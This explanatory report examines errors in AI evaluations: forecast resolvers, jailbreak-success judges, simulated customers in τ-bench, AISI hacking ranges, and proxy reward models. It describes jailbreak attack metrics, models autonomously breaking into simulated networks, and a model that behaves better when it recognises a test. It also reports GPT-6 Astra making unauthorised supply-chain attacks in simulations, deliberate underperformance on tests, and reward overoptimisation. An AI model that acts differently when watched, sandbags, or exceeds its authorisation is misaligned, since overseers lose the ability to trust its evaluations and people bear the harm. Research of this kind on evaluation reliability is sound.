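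Whether an error rate of about 4% matters depends on how far apart the forecasters' scores are and whether the errors favour one of them. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives Brier scores for five models. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 0.134, GPT-5 second with 0.149, and Gemini 2.5 Flash last with 0.179. Random errors are unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as the one between the two Gemini models. They matter more for rare events, where a few false positives can outnumber the true ones, as in the earlier example of an event with a 1% chance.

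The narrower lead over GPT-5 is less secure, because Gemini 3 Pro was both the top forecaster and the main resolver. Suppose Gemini gave an event a 10% chance and GPT-5 gave it 30%, and the event happened but the resolver wrongly marked it as not having happened. Their Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.49 with the correct resolution, but 0.01 and 0.09 with the wrong one, a swing of 0.40 in Gemini's favour. Errors like this on 2% of questions would account for 0.008 of the 0.015 gap, and errors on 4% would account for all of it.

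Two wrong yes/no answers are too few to tell whether the errors favoured Gemini, but the errors are probably not random. FutureSearch notes that agents struggle to prove that an obscure bureaucratic event did not happen, and that Gemini 3 Pro tends to take search snippets at face value. A model that misreads a type of source when forecasting may misread it again when resolving the question. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in all 10,000 random resamples of the questions, but every resample used the same answers, so this doesn't rule out its forecasts and the answers sharing the same errors. A better test would be to resolve the questions with an unrelated model and rescore all the forecasts.

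### Consistency checks

An evaluator can find some mistakes without knowing the outcome, because probabilities must follow certain rules. The chance that people land on Mars by 2030 cannot be higher than the chance that they land by 2035. The chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%.

When a forecaster breaks these rules, an evaluator can tell before the outcome is known that she could have scored better. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it will fail. Her two Brier scores will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not the bill passes. If she had said 50% both times, the total would have been 0.50 either way (lower is better).

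The original ForecastBench collected forecasts that would allow a stricter check. Half of its 1,000 questions for AI models combined two ordinary questions, and the models gave a probability for each of the four possible combinations of outcomes. These four probabilities must add up to 100%, and the two that include a given event happening must add up to the model's separate forecast for that event.

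A forecaster who knows nothing can easily pass such checks. Giving every event a 50% chance and every combination of two events 25% is perfectly consistent. A system can also make its answers consistent by calculating some of them from others. If it gives a US recession and a record high for the stock market a 30% chance each, it can multiply the two to get 9% for both, and fill in 21%, 21% and 49% for the other combinations. These probabilities add up correctly, but multiplying is only valid if the two events are unrelated. If recessions usually prevent record highs, 9% is far too high. The 30% chance of a recession could also be badly wrong without failing any consistency check.

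## Automated judges that decide whether a response is harmful

A safety benchmark sends an AI model requests it should refuse, often after a "jailbreak" attack has altered them to get past the model's safety training. The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which the model complies. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, has 400 text requests, so if a model complies with 60 of them, the attack success rate is 15%.

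Software usually decides which replies count as complying. The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as complying. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents about the danger. The judge counted the warning as complying because it contained no stock refusal phrase. Newer judges are either classifiers trained for the task or general chat models that answer a question such as "Does the response comply with the request?"

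An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Davis and colleagues ran one attack with three small chat models as judges, all using the same prompts, and got success rates of 6%, 10% and 88%. Each judge also guided the attack in its own run, so the three labelled different replies, and judging errors do not explain the whole spread. But the same models also did badly on a fixed set of human-labelled replies, with error rates of about 44%, 43% and 30%. A judge that called every reply harmless would have been wrong 45% of the time, the share that people had labelled harmful.

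### What the labels record

Even a perfect label would record only whether the model complied. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people scored replies from 1 for outright refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. A reply could count as harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. *HarmBench* also counts failed attempts, to separate a model's safety training from its competence. This is reasonable, but the resulting success rate does not measure danger, since a weak model that complied with every request and got everything wrong would score 100%.

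Some of the requests are also harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe even if the judge made no mistakes.

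Judges also differ in what they count as success. *JailMeter* (2026) tested several on 330 replies that were not refusals. People had labelled 73 of them (22%) as successful attacks. One judge, JailbreakRadar, caught 98.6% of these successes, but only 29.1% of the replies it flagged were successes, because it tended to flag any reply that sounded compliant. It must therefore have flagged about three quarters of the replies.

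### Equal accuracy, unequal rates

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. Suppose both models comply with half of all requests and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful replies is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% for the second model, the measured rate is 60%, which is 14 percentage points higher even though the models are equally safe.

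Real judges do vary in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one model's distinctive refusals for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models.

### Accuracy near 50%

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how reliable judges remain when the attack, the model and the topic change. The study sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, either unaltered or with one of four attacks applied. It compared human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

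The researchers supplied 2,370 of the 6,642 human labels themselves and paid for the rest. The paper reports 1,437 replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which are reversed. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also notes that the number of replies falls with each step from score 1 to score 5, so the harmful replies (scores 3 to 5) cannot make up more than 60% of the total.

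The researchers measured accuracy on a sample of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy varied by topic and by the combination of attack and model. On replies to unaltered requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model.

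Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. For Llama's replies, JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% by chance.

People labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so these figures do not measure how the judges would perform on ordinary output. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 replies. It correctly flags 20 harmful ones, wrongly flags 20 harmless ones and correctly passes the other 960, so it is 98% accurate. If people checked only the 40 flagged replies, its measured accuracy would be 50%.

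StrongREJECT flagged every reply in the balanced sample, so it would score exactly 50% there, however accurate it was on other replies. It is not one of the four judges being tested, but the more their mistakes resemble StrongREJECT's, the closer their scores will be to 50%. The filter also removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge.

The labels directly measure StrongREJECT's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. It was only 22% across the labelled replies. The labels contain no information about harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. If it missed many, the success rates based on it could be too low instead of too high.

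### The same classifier at 90%

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) also tested the HarmBench classifier, using 596 replies from the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate it. Three people had labelled each reply. The classifier was 90% accurate, with a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity (which Gao calls recall) of 0.974, so most of its errors were harmless replies classed as harmful. Three general chat models mostly made the opposite error, classing harmful replies as harmless. Their precision was between 0.81 and 0.94, but their sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful replies.

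Both results for the classifier can be right, because the two studies tested it on different kinds of reply. Gao's set includes many replies that the classifier labeled harmless, while another judge had already mislabeled every harmless reply in *A Coin Flip for Safety* as harmful. The newer study also used newer models and some different attacks, and it counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. HarmBench's criteria exclude vague or minimal answers, so the classifier could apply them correctly and still disagree with the newer study's labels.

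The 90% is probably too high. According to *HarmBench*, the developers tuned GPT-4's judging prompts for accuracy on this validation set. They then trained the classifier to imitate GPT-4 over 15 rounds, checking its accuracy on the same set throughout.

They had also used the classifier's verdicts to choose the replies, including some it flagged and some it passed, which can make its sensitivity look too high. Gao's figures imply that it passed 281 of the 596 replies and that 7 of those (2.5%) were harmful. Suppose it judges 10,000 replies and passes 9,000 of them. If 2.5% of those are harmful, it has missed about 225. It has caught 835 harmful replies among the 1,000 it flagged, so its sensitivity is 79% rather than 97%. The true figure could be higher, since most of the 9,000 might be plain refusals.

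Accuracy does not necessarily fall to chance when refusals are left out. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two other human-labelled sets. The HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate on 400 replies that included refusals. On the 330 replies from *JailMeter*, which included no refusals, the best judge, JADES, was 95.2% accurate and a version of StrongREJECT was 93.0% accurate. A judge that called everything harmless would have scored 78%.

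Mu notes that precision was lower on the set without refusals and concludes that such replies are harder to judge. The evidence for this is mixed. Only 22% of the replies in that set are harmful, and precision falls when harmful replies are rarer, even if the judge is just as good. For example, a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a precision of 90% when half the replies are harmful and 72% when 22% are. JADES wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless replies on this set than on the other, 3.9% compared with 5.8%.

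Mu's results also suggest that Gao's chat models did badly partly because they were small and had a simple prompt. JADES and StrongREJECT also ran on a chat model, but it was larger, with 27 billion parameters, and they broke the decision into steps. Gao did not tune the prompt and acknowledges that its wording may explain some of the missed harms. None of these studies used a leading commercial model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided them partly because sending them harmful text to judge often got accounts suspended.

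### Correcting for precision

The simplest correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives. The table shows this correction for the four judges in Gao's study, using counts calculated from the published rates. People had labelled 270 of the 596 replies harmful, so the true rate is 45%.

| Judge | Replies flagged | Reported rate | Precision | Corrected rate | Harmful replies missed |
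|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 53% | 0.835 | 44% | 7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% | 0.810 | 29% | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% | 0.940 | 8% | 223 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% | 0.889 | 3% | 254 |

The correction works well for the classifier, whose errors are nearly all false positives. It makes Phi-3.5-mini's rate less accurate, because that judge's reported rate was already too low, and it barely changes the two Qwen models' rates. Accounting for missed harms also requires an estimate of sensitivity, which a later section covers.

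Precision measured on one test also cannot be applied to another. The classifier wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's set. Suppose it wrongly flagged the same share for a much safer model that complies with only 1% of requests. It would flag about 17% of all replies, and multiplying by 0.835 would give a corrected rate of 14%, but its precision on this model would be only about 6%. An evaluator therefore needs human labels for each combination of model and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

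### When any flagged reply counts

Many attacks produce several replies to each request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them, so the chance of a false positive grows with the number of replies. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among K harmless replies is 1 − 0.99ᴷ. A model that never complied would therefore have a measured attack success rate of 1% with one reply per request, 10% with 10, and 63% with 100.

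In practice the errors are correlated, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will often misclassify similar ones. In the extreme case, 1% of requests always produce false flags and the rest never do, so the measured rate stays at 1% however many replies the attack collects. Real tests fall between this case and full independence.

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate based on the best of many replies measures something different from one based on a single reply. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 replies and the second from a single reply, so the comparison cannot show which method works better.

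*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that correcting for the judge's precision can overturn a ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that can collect thousands of replies per request, had the highest reported success rate on the smallest of the four models. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's replies.

This correction assumes that each request counted as a success has only one flagged reply. Suppose an attack gets flagged replies on 90 of 100 requests and the judge's precision is 22%. If each of the 90 has one flagged reply, about 20 requests really succeeded. If each has ten and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is harmful is 1 − 0.78¹⁰ = 92%, so about 83 requests really succeeded. The researchers therefore suggest collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping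 at the first. This helps less if the judge makes the same mistake on all ten, so people still need to check some of the replies.

### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

An evaluator without human labels might run several judges and trust the verdicts they agree on, but high agreement can occur by chance when most replies are harmless. Two judges that each flag 5% of replies at random will agree 90.5% of the time, because both label most replies harmless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures that subtract this chance agreement.

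Agreement beyond chance is still poor evidence if judges share errors. If four judges were each wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong about the same reply only 0.16% of the time. But on several of the 100 requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels. For three of the judges, accuracy on replies that all the others got wrong was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy on those replies would have been close to its overall accuracy.

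The filter exaggerates this pattern too, since similar judges are likely to make the same mistake when StrongREJECT has wrongly rated a harmless reply as harmful. But *HarmBench* reports shared errors in replies that StrongREJECT had not filtered. Its developers trained a second classifier from a different base model, using half of the first one's training examples. On about 600 replies, the first classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, and they shared 26 of these errors. If the errors had been independent, the classifiers would have shared only three or four.

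The developers concluded that the classifiers were different enough for attackers to practise against one while evaluators scored with the other. But if the second classifier had been used to check the first one's verdicts, it would have caught only 15 of the 41 errors. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make both classifiers appear wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges grading against written criteria agreed with each other more than with human labels, even when the judges came from different companies. Its data could not show whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria or unwritten conventions that the human graders followed.

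Shared errors can also favour particular systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each company to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. The overstatement was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company.

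## Simulated users and simulated environments in agent tests

A simulated user's mistake can change the conversation, while a judge that mislabels a reply changes only the score. If a simulated customer gives the wrong order number, the agent looks up a different order. Even a perfect judge could not correct for this, because it would be grading behaviour that a real customer might never have prompted.

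### One τ-bench task

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, an AI model plays a customer named Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from an order. He wants to exchange his mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and his smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with an RGB backlight, he would rather exchange only the thermostat.

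The agent under test does not see these instructions. It has the shop's policies and tools for reading and changing the order database, and it must learn the rest from the customer. Seshadri and colleagues explain that a program afterwards checks whether the database matches the single correct final state. The program also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer was supposed to receive. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

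Suppose the keyboard is out of stock, so the correct final state contains only the thermostat exchange. If the simulated customer forgets that he should exchange only the thermostat in this case and accepts a keyboard without a backlight, the agent fails the final check for doing what he asks. If he mistakenly states every condition in his first message, the agent can get full credit without asking any questions.

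### Replacing the customer

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so chance may explain part of the gap. The tasks may also have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data. A developer who switched simulated customers between two tests could mistake a gap like this for an improvement in the agent.

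The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen these tasks by running GPT-4o in both roles five times and taking three tasks from each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with US participants. The averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs.

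Some of this pattern would appear even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people, because the researchers sorted the tasks using the same five runs that supplied the simulated success rates. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails all five runs 33% of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks probably had true success rates above zero. If true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs have an average true rate of 14%, and those with three successes average 57%. Using these averages shrinks the two gaps from 31 and 21 points to about 17 and 18. These figures are rough because there were only three tasks at each level. When the researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level.

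Results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. A benchmark that uses one simulated customer cannot reveal these gaps. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city made its results match those of Indian participants better and those of Kenyan participants worse.

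The causes of failure also differed between simulated customers and people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of their instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would probably concentrate on the agent's mistakes and do too little to help confused customers.

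### Cooperative customers and generous ratings

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. With people playing the customer, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8% of the time, and less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the fine-tuned models' trouble following complex instructions, since these models did not behave much like people either.

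The simulated customers were more patient and more forthcoming than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Its messages were also more often polite (49%, compared with 15%). Simulated customers tended to give details such as order numbers before the agent asked. When something went wrong, they usually suggested another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

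In both studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither can show whether testing with simulated customers would rank agents in the wrong order, though this could easily happen. Suppose agent A asks good questions and succeeds 70% of the time, whether or not the customer's request is clear. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time with clear requests but only 40% with vague ones. If half of real customers are vague, B succeeds 60% of the time and A is better. With simulated customers who are never vague, B scores 80% and appears better.

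Some evaluators also ask the simulated customer to rate the conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% of the scale overall. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People's judgments of success had little relation to the result of τ-bench's final check. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and about 67% of those that passed. Neither measure is clearly right. A customer may be happy with an exchange that the agent charged to the wrong card, and later audits found problems with some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

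### Following instructions and acting like a person

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they act like people. It tests seven simulated users on 375 tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turns the user's private instructions into a few rules, such as not giving a phone number until the agent asks for it, and then checks every conversation against them.

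| Simulated user | Agent's success rate | Conversations in which the user broke no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent's success rate varied by 15 points, but it did not reliably indicate whether the simulated user had followed its instructions. As simulated users, Qwen broke rules in far more conversations than Gemini, yet the agent succeeded almost equally often with both. The simulated user broke at least one rule in 24.4% of all successful conversations.

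Many simulated-user violations don't show up in the success rate because the most common one, giving information too early, lowered it by only 4 points on average. Abandoning or changing the goal lowered it by 52 points but happened much less often. Early disclosure still changed what the test measured. In successful conversations where it happened, the agent made about one fewer tool call because it had less to find out. In one telecoms conversation, the simulated user claimed to be turning off Airplane Mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

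The AI judge makes errors too when checking whether simulated users follow the rules. Jain and Sandhu also searched the telecoms logs for conversations in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, a check that needs no AI judge. They found 54, and in 23 of them Claude had judged that the user followed every rule.

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unrealistic. Real customers often misunderstand things or forget part of what they wanted, so a simulated user that never does either makes the agent's job easier. Realistic behavior can also break the instructions, as when a caller begins with her name and phone number. Following the instructions matters more for comparing agents on the task as its designers intended, while realism matters more for predicting how an agent will do with customers. Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that they measure only how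 well simulated users follow instructions, and they recommend using their score alongside tests with people.

### A hacking test without defenders

Safety evaluators simulate whole environments because they cannot let an AI model attack a real company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a way in.

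AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder cyber range with no planted attack route. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and experts had reviewed its security. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

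The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an attack and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions.

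Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which gave them fewer ways in. The network was also smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search.

To succeed against a real company, an attacker has to get in, move through the network to the target, and avoid being stopped. If a model has a 30% chance of getting in, a 95% chance of then reaching the target, and a 20% chance of not being stopped by defenders along the way, its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.2, or about 6%. Zero Energy measured mainly the second of these chances. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the model's true success rate on this range above 78%, with 95% confidence, but they don't measure the other two. All 12 runs also used the same network, and another might be harder.

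The test still supports the main conclusion that both Astra models can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened network without human help, at least from a foothold inside. The lack of defenders made an attack easier to finish, but the models still had to find the route themselves. Their lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also holds for this range, if all three models had the same head start, though AISI acknowledges that Sol might have solved the range with more time or different prompts.

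The test does not show whether the models could get in from outside, whether they could go unnoticed in a network with active defenders, or what someone could do with the public version. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable as a description of the models' abilities. But the 100% success rate is not a floor for attacks on real companies, because an alert security team could push the rate well below it. AISI plans to test future models both from outside the network and from a foothold inside, which would separate the ability to get in from the ability to go unnoticed.

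Tests on real systems avoid some of these doubts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. AISI has had models look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, and they helped staff find and fix several real problems. Neither test is directly comparable with Zero Energy, because the tasks were different.

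### When a model recognises the test

A simulated environment can also give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The simulated customers in τ-bench provide many clues. Using the rates above and treating messages as independent, a set of eight messages would contain no short ones in 92% of conversations with GPT-4o but only 6% of those with people. Receiving eight such messages therefore raises the odds that the customer is simulated about 14-fold, which would take a starting probability of 50% to about 93%. The real increase is smaller because some people write long messages every time, but an agent could combine this clue with others, such as politeness.

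The resulting error depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour. Let r be the share of tests that the model takes to be tests, and s the share of real situations that it wrongly takes to be tests. Let t be its rate of harmful actions when it thinks it is in a test, and d the rate when it thinks the situation is real. The test then measures rt + (1 − r)d, while the rate in real use is st + (1 − s)d. The difference is

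measured rate − real rate = (r − s)(t − d).

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests (r) and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests (s). It acts harmfully 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test (t) and 10% of the time otherwise (d). The measured rate of harmful action is then 2.8% in tests, but the rate in real use is 9.6%. The two rates would be equal if the model were as likely to think it was in a test during real use as during a test (r = s), or if it acted harmfully equally often whatever it thought (t = d).

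Recognition can also change rankings. A second model with the same t, d and s that recognizes only 5% of tests as tests would have a measured rate of 9.6%. The two models are equally harmful in real use, but the one better at recognizing tests appears more than three times as safe.

The error can go in the other direction if a model breaks rules more freely when it thinks nobody can be hurt. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This rate overstates the danger in real use if the model recognised the simulations and treated them as a game, but understates it if the model recognised them and held back.

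Tests of ability are less vulnerable, at least when the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into Zero Energy just by realising that the network was simulated. But a model could fail such a test on purpose to appear less capable, so a failure is weaker evidence about its ability than a success.

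## Learned evaluators used as the true objective in alignment experiments

When developers train a model to score well with an evaluator, the evaluator's mistakes can shape what the model learns. This is a problem in training from human feedback, a common way to make AI models more helpful. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to predict which responses people prefer. The model in training, called the *policy*, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model only approximates people's preferences, so with enough training the policy can end up writing responses that score well but that people dislike, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

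*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) demonstrated the effect with real people. It trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimised them to different degrees against a reward model, and asked people to compare the results with existing summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under strong optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The study's training data alone took thousands of hours of human labelling. Measuring the effect for many reward models and at many points during training would take far more labelling.

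### A model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing the people with a large reward model. This was their gold evaluator, the model whose preferences count as the truth, and it had 6 billion parameters. The experiment has three steps:

1. The gold evaluator scores pairs of responses and labels the higher-scoring one as better, which gives 100,000 labelled pairs.
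2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these labels. They are the *proxies*.
3. The researchers optimise a policy against one of the proxies and use the gold evaluator to check whether its responses are really improving.

The gold evaluator is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

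The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R first rises and then falls as n grows, following

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the policy's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 responses per prompt, and returns to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

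The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. At that upper limit, 100 prompts would produce 6 million responses, far more than people could read.

A gold evaluator is also more consistent than people are. The one in this experiment always preferred the same response when given the same pair, while the researchers in the summarisation study agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. Human labels therefore contain noise that the gold evaluator's labels lack, and real scores could start to fall at a different point.

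### Claims that need no human judgment

These experiments can show what happens when a system is optimised against an imperfect proxy. The objective is defined as whatever the gold evaluator prefers, so the reference has no error by definition. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rely on this to compare training methods in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They used a reward model with 340 billion parameters as their "Ground-Truth Judge" and noted that any reasonable reward model would do, because they assume its verdicts are true.

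They first used their best method to optimise a 70-billion-parameter policy directly against this judge. The judge rated the policy's responses above those of the starting model 85.7% of the time. When they used the same method with a proxy trained on the judge's labels, the figure was only 52.9%. During that training, the proxy's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell.

The gap between 85.7% and 52.9% shows how much the policy lost by learning from a proxy. This conclusion would hold even if the judge were bad at assessing quality. The size of the loss might differ with another judge, though, because some judges are easier to imitate than others.

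Researchers still use the design to study how much preference data a proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled pairs and K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. If K is large enough, going from 1,000 pairs to a million doubles log M and so raises the improvement by only about 41%. If K is too large for the amount of data, the policy risks overoptimising against the proxy.

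None of these results shows that people would prefer the optimised responses. Gao and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, without testing how well the labels reflect what people want.

### From Reddit votes to trained writers

Raychev and colleagues used the same design in October 2026 to find out which kind of judge is best for training a creative-writing model. Preferences pass along a chain from Reddit readers to the final policies.

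**The gold evaluator was trained on Reddit votes.** The pairs of stories come from the *LitBench* dataset (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). Both stories in a pair answer the same Reddit writing prompt, and each has at least 10 votes. The winner has clearly more votes even though it was posted later, so its lead does not come from having been online longer. Winners were originally longer in 65% of pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. The gold evaluator trained on these pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model described earlier, agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

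The gold evaluator then chose the better story in each of about 21,800 more pairs, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its choices. Among these proxies, *answer-only* judges name the better story immediately, while *reasoning* judges write out their reasoning first.

**Proxies train the policies.** A policy writes two stories for the same prompt, the proxy picks one, and training makes the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. This repeats with new stories as the policy changes.

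Every 10 training steps, the researchers saved a sample of each policy's stories. The gold evaluator compared stories from different samples, and the results gave each sample an Elo rating, as in chess. The main comparison includes 16 training runs and about 750 samples, which would have been very expensive for people to rank.

On fixed pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges predicted the gold evaluator's choices more accurately than answer-only judges of every size tested. But in seven of eight settings with matched policy and judge sizes, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The exception was the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Answer-only judges had an average advantage of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

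The advantage was clearly above zero in five of the eight settings, but this finding accounts only for random variation in the comparisons between stories. The researchers ran each setting once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

Even when the format stayed the same, a more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy. One reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced a better policy. Overall accuracy does not show which pairs a judge gets wrong, and some mistakes do more harm in training than others. In a run with another reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell 301 points.

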